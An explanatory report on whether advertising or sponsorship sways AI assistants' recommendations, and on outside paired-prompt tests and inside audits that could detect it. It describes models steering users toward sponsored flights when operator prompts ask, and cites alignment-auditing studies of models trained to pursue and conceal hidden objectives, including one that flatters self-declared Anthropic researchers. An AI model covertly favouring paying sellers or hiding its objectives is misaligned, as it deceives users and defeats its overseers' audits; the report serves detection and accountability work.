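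View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the models were just following instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one. Both points are fair, but the experiment does show what an operator can get from these models with a few lines of text, which is what matters for a travel site that runs on one of them. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT or Claude steers people in its maker's own app. The flights had comparable schedules, which makes the higher price hard to justify, and the researchers chose the sponsors at random, so a preference for a particular airline can't explain the results.

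A model's advice can also depend on whom it is told it works for. According to Pouryousef and colleagues' summary of Davood Wadi and Yu Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), agents were less reluctant than usual to choose items labelled "Sponsored" when the system prompt said that they worked for a booking platform. Claude could therefore give different advice to someone using it directly and someone using a travel site built on it, even if the site never asked it to favour anyone.

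Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* argues that both the company that trains a model and the business that deploys it should be fiduciaries, legally required to act in the user's best interests and disclose conflicts of interest. This duty would cover the deploying business, which an ad-free pledge by the model's maker does not. Courts would still have to decide how much loyalty a store that deploys an assistant owes its shoppers.

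### A short request that helps

Users can counter some of this steering themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI, adding one of four short requests to the user's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
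| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The title slightly overstates the table's effect. The most successful request also includes an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone produced most of the effect with the open-weight models. The researchers never tested a table without it, so the experiment doesn't show how well a table would help someone choosing a mattress or a therapist, who can't reduce the decision to price so easily.

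The absolute rates are also uncertain, because another model judged what each answer recommended. Depending on the judge, the same 1,000 answers from the open-weight models contained sponsored recommendations 47% to 71% of the time. The effect of the winning request barely changed with the judge, so the evidence for the remedy is more reliable than the estimate of the problem's size. But the researchers tested the request only on flights and didn't test any Claude model.

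If a travel site gives the model only its partners' flights, the model's comparison table will be neutral among those partners but leave out all other flights. Asking for a table also doesn't help people who don't know what to compare. Both OpenAI models mentioned payday loans or lenders in all 100 of their answers to a user in financial distress, and someone who needs money urgently is unlikely to ask for a comparison first.

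### Who starts the purchase and who is listed first

Anthropic's rule that users, not advertisers, should initiate third-party interactions does some good. It should stop Claude from mentioning a hotel chain while someone is describing their insomnia, which is roughly the behavior Anthropic's Super Bowl ads mocked.

A rule that the user must initiate any purchase doesn't determine which seller comes first. Suppose a user has connected a booking service to Claude and asks for a hotel in Lisbon. The service finds forty suitable hotels and puts one that pays it a higher commission at the top. Claude keeps that order and recommends the first hotel. Everyone has followed the rule, because the user started the search, chose the tool and approved the booking, but the commission still decided which hotel Claude recommended.

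Anthropic's policy is to ignore partnerships when Claude lists connected apps. This should keep payments from determining which booking service Claude suggests, but the service still chooses the order in which it lists hotels.

Anthropic could add a promise never to accept a payment that depends on which seller Claude recommends, a commitment entirely within its control. It could also have Claude sort a tool's results by what the user asked for, such as price or distance from the station, and tell the user when it has kept the tool's order. Sorting can't restore a hotel that the booking service left out for refusing to pay, so for an expensive trip it would still be worth checking a second service.

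## Testing an assistant's answers from outside

Anyone can see an ad beside an answer, but finding out whether money has changed the answer requires collecting and comparing many answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights is right that a user can't audit this alone. A consumer organisation could detect strong, widespread influence, but it would find it much harder to prove that anyone had paid for it.

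### What one user can check

Labelled ads are the easiest thing to check for. *ChatGPT ads are live* (2026), an early look at the format by the marketing company Adthena, describes a "Sponsored by" line on each ad and an "About this ad" option that shows who paid and why the user is seeing it. If Anthropic placed even one ad like that in Claude, a screenshot would be enough to show that it had broken its pledge.

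The absence of a label is much weaker evidence, because labels show only declared advertising. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, detected 1,346 ads, of which 543 were formal advertisements and another 52 carried a disclosure. The remaining 751 (56%) were undisclosed.

Links can also reveal a payment. An affiliate link contains a code the shop uses to identify whom to pay, often near the end of the address after a word such as "tag" or "aff". Some links pass through several other addresses first, so it helps to check the address again after clicking. A code shows that someone may earn a commission, but the recipient could be the owner of a connected tool or of a website the assistant copied the link from. A tag that only names ChatGPT as the source of the visit doesn't indicate a payment.

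Users can also keep dated copies of what the company promised. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI's ad rules had changed four times since March. Someone who subscribes because of a pledge should save the pledge, the terms and the relevant help pages that day, for instance in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which archives web pages. The copies would show what the company told customers when they paid, which matters in a legal claim. Some companies have promised little that anyone could check. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* found that Meta's official sources didn't disclose whether advertisers could pay for a place or a ranking in Meta AI's answers.

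Reading answers carefully is not a reliable check. Tang and Shin (2026) write in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that many participants in their research said the AI had influenced their decisions, but that people often missed the ads. Comparing answers with a friend doesn't help much either, because the brands listed vary even for the same prompt. In a study described in Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, hundreds of volunteers ran 2,961 prompts, and the chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI search would list the same brands twice for the same prompt was below 1 in 100.

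### A paired-prompt test, step by step

In a paired-prompt test, testers ask the same question many times with one detail changed, such as the date, the user's plan or the assistant, to see whether that detail affects the answers. A consumer organisation that suspects a shoe company has a deal with an assistant's maker could run such a test as follows.

1. Choose the product categories. Running shoes belong on the list, along with a few categories where nobody suspects a deal, which show how much answers change anyway. The organisation should write down what it expects to find before it collects any answers.

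2. Write neutral questions that name no brand. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests without mentioning any tool. Varied questions also keep the result from depending on one phrase. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, used 23 questions for each of nine kinds of shopper, such as budget-conscious or health-minded, or 207 questions per topic.

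3. Fix the account and settings. Every question needs a new chat, with memory off and the same country, language and plan. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* notes that a user's previous chats affect which ads appear, and they could affect an answer too. Two identical accounts make a useful control, because any difference between them is noise. Pouryousef and colleagues cite earlier research that used such accounts and found personalisation in 11.7% of Google results. Testers should also use the app that ordinary people use, since GPT-4o's preference for itself appeared on ChatGPT's website but not through the API.

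4. Repeat each question. When comparing two plans, testers should alternate between them, so that an update to the model affects both.

5. Code the recommendations, which means turning each answer into a list of brands. Rienecker and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the top five names from each answer five times, kept the names with the most votes, and had a person merge duplicates and check a sample. Some answers contain no clear choice (Ong and Vikati could extract one from 85.3%), so the testers need a rule for those in advance. Search Engine Land recommends counting how often a brand appears and ignoring its position, which is too unstable to mean much. Whoever does the coding shouldn't know which group an answer came from.

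6. Compare the groups. Comparing dates can reveal a new deal, comparing plans can reveal influence confined to free users, and comparing assistants can reveal influence confined to one maker.

7. Correct for multiple comparisons. Ten categories with five brands each give 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of them would look significant by chance.

The organisation should then publish its questions, settings and code. *Just Ask for a Table* warns that in this kind of research "small implementation choices quietly translate into large measured differences", and a company accused of taking payments would look for such choices.

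### How many answers it takes

Suppose the assistant recommended the shoe brand in 20% of its answers before the suspected deal, and the organisation wants to be able to detect a rise to 25%. The standard formula for the number of answers in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.20 and 0.25. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a real change of this size 80% of the time. The squared term is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.3475 and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 1,090.

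The last column of the table applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, a result counts as statistically significant only if it would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

| Change in the brand's share | Answers per group, one comparison | Answers per group, 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 35% to 47.6% | 240 | 510 |
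| 20% to 30% | 290 | 630 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,090 | 2,370 |
| 20% to 22% | 6,500 | 14,200 |

The first row shows the effect that labelled drug ads had on chatbots' choice of treatment in the experiment Shryock reported. An effect that large is fairly easy to detect, but halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers required.

One user can't collect this many answers. Detecting the rise from 20% to 25% takes 2,180 answers across both groups, or 109 days at 20 new chats a day. Detecting the rise to 22% takes 13,000 answers, or almost two years, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

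A consumer organisation with 100 volunteers would need only 22 answers from each for the larger change. It could also automate the questions through the API, although the API may not behave like the app. At 13.6 cents per question, the price from the earlier Claude Fable 5.2 example, 2,180 answers would cost about $300. Several organisations could share the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing (2026)*, which is about how models treat different groups of people, points out that auditors who pool their queries split the cost and get a larger, more representative sample.

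The formula treats every answer as independent, which is optimistic. Asking one question a thousand times shows how the assistant answers that question but reveals little about its shopping advice in general, so asking many questions a few times each is better. Rienecker and colleagues asked each of their 207 questions five times, which gives 1,035 answers per topic for each assistant, close to the number needed here.

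Researchers have already worked on this scale. Communicate Online reports that the 3,602 ads Lurie and colleagues collected from ChatGPT came from 191 advertisers. That averages only 19 ads per advertiser, so even 127,000 conversations would show little about whether ChatGPT favours any one of them.

Ads next to answers make another comparison possible. The same question sometimes produces an ad for a brand and sometimes doesn't, so testers can check whether the answer mentions the brand more often when its ad is there. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) describes a study in which the marketing software company SE Ranking ran 50,000 prompts in 20 categories. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026) reports that 25.94% of commercial queries to ChatGPT produced ads. At that rate, collecting 1,090 answers with an ad of any kind would take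 about 4,200 commercial prompts. Testers should compare answers to the same question because OpenAI matches ads to the topic, so a shoe company's ads will naturally appear near answers that mention its shoes.

### Brands that models favour for free

Even a very large sample of answers can only show that an assistant favours a brand. Proving a paid deal is hard mainly because models strongly favour some brands without anyone paying for it.

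Rienecker and colleagues put their questions to three assistants in March 2025, almost a year before ChatGPT started showing ads. The table shows each assistant's favourite in five of the ten topics and the share of answers that included it among the top five recommendations.

| Topic | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | Nike, 85.9% | Brooks, 69.8% | Nike, 72.5% |
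| Smartphones | Samsung, 97.1% | Samsung, 91.0% | Samsung, 100% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott, 77.2% | Marriott, 64.4% | Marriott, 42.5% |
| Electric cars | Tesla, 92.2% | Tesla, 90.7% | Tesla, 88.9% |
| Telecommunications | T-Mobile, 93.2% | Verizon, 88.0% | Verizon, 85.5% |

Averaged over all ten topics, the favourite appeared in 70% to 76% of answers, depending on the assistant. The researchers asked their questions in English from Sweden, yet the models mostly recommended American companies. Some of these figures are unsurprising, since few companies make popular smartphones and a list of five will usually include Samsung. But the researchers found that American brands were much more common in the models' running-shoe recommendations than in the market, where four of the ten largest brands by sales were American.

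The three assistants agreed on the favourite in five of the ten topics, although one assistant comes from a Chinese company. A secret deal is unlikely to explain this, since a favourite such as Marriott would have had to pay all three makers. Rienecker and colleagues suggest that the models picked up these preferences from text that mentions some brands more often or more positively, and that users' feedback then reinforced them. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

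Two models can favour different brands simply because they were trained on different text and in different ways. A tester could easily mistake such a difference for paid influence. In the running-shoe results, someone who compared only Gemini with ChatGPT would find that Gemini favours Brooks and might suspect that Brooks pays Google, but the study contains no evidence of this.

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) isolated the effect of a known brand name. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. Every product had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, so an even-handed model would choose the real brand about 10% of the time. The models chose it in all 670 valid trials.

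The preference for known brands was strong but easy to overturn. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand needed a rating only 0.075 stars higher, or a price 7.3% lower, to be chosen half the time. The known name therefore seems to have acted more as a tiebreaker than as an overriding factor. Preferring a familiar brand can be sensible, since a moisturiser that millions of people have used is less risky than one nobody has heard of.

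When the invented brand's rating was 0.1 stars higher, Claude chose it only 22% of the time, compared with 83% for Gemini and 92% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude favored the famous brand most, even though its maker has pledged not to take advertisers' money. This suggests that favoring a famous brand is not a reliable sign of payment.

A skew in an assistant's answers is weak evidence of a secret deal, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that 1% of product categories involve a secret deal, and that the assistant has a strong favourite in 90% of the categories with a deal and 50% of those without. (In Rienecker and colleagues' study, each model included its favourite in more than 80% of its answers in at least half of the topics.) Among 10,000 categories, 90 would have both a deal and a strong favourite, and 4,950 would have a strong favourite but no deal. Finding a strong favourite would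 therefore raise the probability of a deal from 1% to only 1.8%.

### A shift that follows a contract

A change in the recommendations is better evidence than a long-standing preference, especially if it follows a contract. Suppose the shoe brand's share rises from 20% to 26% in the month after it signs with the assistant's maker, while in a rival assistant it rises from 20% to 21%. Subtracting the rival's change removes whatever affected both, such as a popular new shoe, and leaves five percentage points to explain. The test needs about 2,100 answers from each assistant both before and after the contract, or roughly 8,500 in total.

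The organisation needs answers from before the contract, so it has to start collecting them before it suspects a deal. Secret deals have no public date, but some partnerships do. Claude's Booking.com connector dates from April 2026, for example, so anyone who saved Claude's travel advice from March could check whether Claude now mentions the company more often. An increase could still have an innocent explanation, because Claude can be more helpful with a service it can use.

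Model updates are probably the most common cause of sudden shifts. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* compares five Claude models on the same programming requests, with 810 answers from each. The share in which Claude wrote its own code instead of choosing an outside tool rose from 11% with Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% with Fable 5. For caching, a way of storing data for quick reuse, it rose from 0% to 57%. No outside supplier would pay for that change, since it took business away from suppliers. Anthropic does charge by the token, so it may earn slightly more when Claude writes more code. Testers can repeat the questions on an older model if the API still offers it. If the old model's answers haven't changed, the shift probably came with the new one.

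Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* shows how testers can go wrong by relying on dates alone. The marketing agency examined 206,412 ChatGPT answers and found that citations per answer rose from 5.7 to 10.4, starting on 1 December 2025. It called this a "smoking gun" for advertising, which OpenAI announced on 16 January, but it didn't consider whether OpenAI had updated the model or its web search. Altman told staff at the start of December to put off work on ads and concentrate on improving ChatGPT. A change meant to give better answers would explain the extra citations at least as well as advertising.

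Seer also attributed opposite results to advertising. It explained a rise in brands' visibility in December as testing for ads, and a fall in January as OpenAI making free exposure scarce so that brands would pay. An organisation that writes down its prediction in advance can't reinterpret its results this way. Seer's finding that 55.8% of brands lost visibility represents only 24 of 43 brands.

Web search could also cause a shift, because the assistant may have found different pages. Chu and Hou built a simple search step that passed only some of the ten products to the model. When it passed five, the famous brand was never among them, so the models never chose it. When it passed all ten, the models chose the famous brand every time. Testers should save the sources behind each answer and repeat the test with search turned off. If the shift disappears, it probably came from the search results,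 although a company could sell influence over those results too.

A brand can also change an assistant's answers by rewriting its own product descriptions. When Chu and Hou added made-up claims of clinical evidence to an invented brand's description, the share of cases in which the models chose it over the real brand rose from about 4% to 73%. A shoe company that signs a partnership may well hire a copywriter to rewrite its descriptions in the same month. The test would then detect the effect of the new descriptions, even if nobody had paid the assistant's maker.

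A company accused of selling influence would find it harder to attribute changes to an update if they all followed the contract's terms. If the contract covers only the United States, the brand's share should rise there and stay the same in Canada, even though the same model serves both countries. If the contract ends, the share should fall again.

### What outside tests can miss

A test that finds no difference can rule out a large influence but not a small one. With 1,090 answers per group and a brand share of about 20%, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. A company could sell a two-point advantage across millions of answers and would probably pass the test. Regular testing would still make a large breach riskier, and the chance of detection strongly affects whether cheating is profitable.

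Rare influence is also hard to rule out. In one of Chu and Hou's experiments, certain brands received no recommendations in 1,414 trials, but the true recommendation rate could still have been as high as 0.26%. If an assistant gave 100 million shopping answers a week, influence at that rate could affect 260,000 of them.

Targeted influence is even harder to detect. Suppose a company favours the shoe brand only for the 2% of users most likely to buy, and raises its share among them from 20% to 60%. Across all users, the share rises to 20.8%, and detecting that would take about 40,000 answers per group. The real test would be even less likely to detect the influence, because new accounts with no history might never fall into that 2%. The company might also recognise a burst of identical questions from new accounts as a test and answer neutrally.

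A test that only counts how often products are named would also miss a change in tone. In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, flat descriptions of rival books were associated with more choices of sponsored books, so testers should record how the assistant describes each product as well as whether it appears. Comparing answers from different dates can't reveal a deal that began before the first measurement.

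Volunteers could submit answers from their real accounts, which have the personal history that test accounts lack. But that history would make it hard for testers to tell whether a recommendation was paid for or was simply good advice for that user. If the assistant recommends Brooks shoes to a runner who once mentioned flat feet, the reason may be the runner's feet rather than a payment from Brooks.

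## Checks that need access to the company

An outside test can show that an assistant has started to favour a shoe brand, but not whether the brand paid for it. An auditor inside the company could look for the payment, the instruction or the training that caused the change. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an audit of Anthropic's ad-free pledge or of OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

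### What each record would show

| Record | What it could reveal | What an auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | An instruction to favour a sponsor | A preference trained into the model |
| Code connecting ads and answers | Ad data reaching the model | Influence through training |
| Training objectives and data | A reward for sales, or documents promoting a brand | Preferences that arose by accident |
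| Logs of product experiments | A version launched because it earned more | Decisions made without an experiment |
| Contracts and accounts | Who paid, how much and for what | Influence that nobody paid for |

System prompts are the only one of these records that is already partly public. Anthropic has published the main prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, so anyone can search them for a brand name. But in 2025 the published text left out the longer instructions for tools such as web search, where a rule about ranking products would most naturally go. It also doesn't include operators' own prompts, and readers have to trust that Anthropic uses the version it publishes. An auditor could compare that version with what the company's servers send to the model, on dates the company doesn't choose.

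OpenAI's separation of ads from answers is also fairly easy to check from inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the ad system turns the conversation into search queries, while a language model reads the chat and suggests ads. Information therefore has to flow from the chat to the ad system, but an engineer with access to the code could check that nothing flows back unless the user asks about an ad. The engineer should also check whether the model that suggests ads shares any training with the one that writes answers.

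Training records are harder to interpret, because a list of reward signals doesn't show how the model will behave as a result. An auditor who read OpenAI's list in April 2025 would have seen that the company had added users' thumbs-up clicks, but might not have predicted the flattery that followed.

Logs of product experiments could help explain how a commercial bias developed without anyone ordering it. Suppose a company tries two versions of a model, users rate them equally, and the second produces 2% more ad clicks. If the company launches the second version for that reason, the log would show it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many AI safety risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Apollo tests whether AI models work against their developers, but the argument applies equally to advertising.

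### Why money is easier to audit

Payments are easier to audit than bias in answers. A payment has an amount and a date, and an auditor can compare the payer's records with the recipient's. A biased answer leaves no such records, and two honest experts could disagree about whether Claude described a shoe too favorably.

Anthropic now has to publish audited accounts because its shares are listed. Financial auditors look mainly for errors large enough to matter to investors, and one rule of thumb puts the threshold at 0.5% to 1% of revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, that is $336 million to $672 million a year. The earlier rough estimate of what ads in Claude could earn, $440 million, falls within that range, so the accounts would probably reveal a full advertising business. A $50 million deal with one retailer would be about 0.07% of revenue and could disappear into a larger total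 without breaking any accounting rule. (Auditors also consider what a payment was for, so a small illegal one can still count as material, but they have to find it first.)

Payment can also be a discount. If Amazon took 0.1% off Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment in return for more favourable advice about its cloud, the discount would be worth $110 million and would appear in the accounts only as slightly lower computing costs. There is no evidence of such a deal, but an auditor would need to read the contracts as well as the revenue figures to check for one. The auditor would need OpenAI's contracts too, because OpenAI sells ads openly and its ad income alone wouldn't show whether any advertiser had bought more than labelled ads.

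An audit of the pledge could set a much lower threshold than an ordinary financial audit and cover every contract with a partner instead of a sample. If five of 2,000 contracts contained a clause about recommendations, a random sample of 200 would include at least one of them only about 41% of the time. An AI model, preferably from a different company, could read all 2,000 and flag suspicious clauses for a lawyer.

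Even a perfect audit of the company's finances would not detect unpaid influence. Nobody paid for Claude's tendency to favour Anthropic in the tests by Betley and colleagues or, as far as anyone knows, for the models' tendency to favour Marriott.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can find a secret preference by examining the model. They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the automated scoring used to train it, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

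Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. In one example from its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent correctly suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, a bias similar to one an advertiser might pay for.

| Investigators | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | The model's weights (its internal numbers) and its training data | All three found the objective |
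| One human team | Conversation with the model through an API | Did not find it |
| A single AI agent | Conversation, training-data search and tools for reading the model's internal activity | Found it in 13% of runs |
| Many AI agents pooling their findings | The same | Found it in 42% of runs |

Ordinary users are in a worse position than the team that failed, because that team knew it was investigating something. One team's failure is weak evidence, since the team may just have been less lucky or less skilled than the others. But the agents' results help explain the difference between the teams. Anthropic found that searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity were key to solving the puzzle, and outsiders can do neither with Claude or ChatGPT.

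A larger experiment is slightly more encouraging for outsiders. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. An AI investigator could chat with a model and then make ten guesses. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which has the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58%. People can't do this in the ordinary ChatGPT or Claude apps. Tools for reading the model's internal activity did worse than the raw-text tool, so access to the internals doesn't help much unless the auditor knows how to use it.

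One hidden behaviour resembles commercial influence aimed only at likely buyers. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this through chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, it repeatedly produced users from Anthropic. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the versions.

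Unlike these investigators, an auditor testing for paid influence knows what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues note that checking a suspicion is much easier than coming up with the right one. They also used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and stronger models might do better. But success across all the tools averaged only 22.2% on the models that were hardest to audit, and a company determined to hide a preference could train its model the same way those models were trained.

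Wu and Che (2026) report the most relevant result for advertising in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. They trained two small open models to promote an invented dessert brand, among other planted objectives. To find the objectives, they compared each model's internal activity with that of four other models and examined what the comparison couldn't explain. In all six runs they scored, the planted objective ranked first among the unexplained features. Two standard methods failed on the one model the researchers tested them on.

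Comparing models this way might help with the main weakness of outside tests, which is that they can't easily distinguish a paid preference from ordinary fame. If every model favors Nike, that preference should count as normal, whereas a preference found in only one model would stand out. Nobody has tried this on a real brand in a model as large as Claude or ChatGPT, and it couldn't show that anyone had paid. Anthropic and OpenAI would also have to provide access to their models' internals.

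### Who is checking now

OpenAI's October 2026 statement on advertising has a section headed "Building confidence in alignment with our Ads Principles". The outside checks it announced are pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, two companies that verify where ads appear. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT as Platform Reaches 1.2 Billion* (2026), Integral Ad Science will assess how well OpenAI's safeguards work across a range of scenarios, to give advertisers more transparency about brand safety. Users may also benefit if this keeps ads away from people in distress. But advertisers mainly want to know whether their ads appeared beside something embarrassing, and neither pilot, as described, tests whether ads affect answers.

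OpenAI has given outsiders much more access to examine safety. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models, and talk to the staff responsible, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). An auditor of answer independence would need nearly the same access, plus the contracts. None of the four has announced that it will examine advertising.

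The terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI show what a company will currently accept. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks of access from early December. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

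Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised in September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce agrees that its own access isn't "employee-level". The difference would matter even more for advertising, because an employee might overhear that a partner wants better placement, while an evaluator who can see only approved documents probably wouldn't.

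### A scheme that could work

The company would first have to make a claim that an auditor could test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. OpenAI says it "will always remain true" that ChatGPT's answers are independent and unbiased, but no auditor could certify a model as unbiased. A narrower claim would work better. For example, Anthropic might state that, between January and June 2027, it received no money, discount or other benefit for changing what Claude says in Anthropic's own apps, and that it didn't instruct, train or select Claude to increase another company's sales. The claim needs dates because companies change their policies.

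The work requires two kinds of auditor, because few accountants can interpret a reward signal and few AI researchers can trace a rebate.

| Part of the claim | Auditor | Access | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment for influence | Accounting firm | All partner contracts, payments, discounts and staff bonus targets | Twice a year |
| No instruction to favour a seller | Technical assessor | A complete log of system prompts, and the code of any ad system | Four unannounced visits a year |
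| No training or selection for sales | Technical assessor | Reward signals, training data and experiment results | Every major model release |

The company could give each entry in the prompt log a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. If the company sends the auditors these fingerprints as it creates them, it can't secretly rewrite the log before a visit. A consumer organisation could run outside tests alongside the audit and tell the auditors where to look.

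The auditors should publish the claim they tested, their methods, what they asked to see, what the company refused and whether they found a breach. Contracts and training methods can stay secret, since a reader needs the conclusion more than the evidence. This requires some trust, but a limit on redactions would help, such as the one in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

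Staff may be the best source of evidence, because a secret deal needs people to negotiate it, carry it out and record the income. If 20 employees know about a deal and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. Doubling each person's chance to 2% raises this to 33%. People in on a secret tend to be loyal, so the real figures may be lower, but better protection for staff who report could still deter a company considering a deal.

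Anthropic's listing brings its staff under US laws that protect people who report fraud against shareholders. A hidden payment might mislead users without defrauding any investor, so the company should add its own protection. It could let employees contact the auditors directly and confidentially, release them from secrecy agreements for that purpose, and agree to have an independent arbitrator review any dismissal that follows. The auditors must also be able to act on what employees tell them. Under its current terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can independently establish it. An advertising audit should at least let the auditors disclose that they received a serious allegation and couldn't resolve it.

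The fees would be small for a leading AI company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Two rounds a year on that scale would cost about $1.9 million, assuming $40,000 per person per month. With another $1 million for accountants, the total would be under 0.005% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. The larger burdens are the demands on engineers' time and the risk of leaks, since every visitor who can read training methods could take them to a competitor. A small start-up might reasonably decide that it can't spare the time or accept the risk.

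Securing the auditor's independence is harder than securing the money. An auditor that Anthropic hires and can replace would face the same temptation as a rating agency that bond issuers pay. Transluce avoids this by refusing payment, but it still relies on OpenAI for access. The two haven't settled the details of a fuller assessment planned for early 2027, and an assessor that hopes to be let back in has a reason to soften its criticism. A company could also try to buy its assessor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

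A consumer organisation could appoint the auditors for a fixed term, such as four years, and pay them from fees that the company puts into a separate account at the start. The auditors would do no other work for the company and would agree not to sell their business to it during the term or for two years afterwards. The company could still withdraw their access, but they would then publish a list of what they hadn't been able to check.
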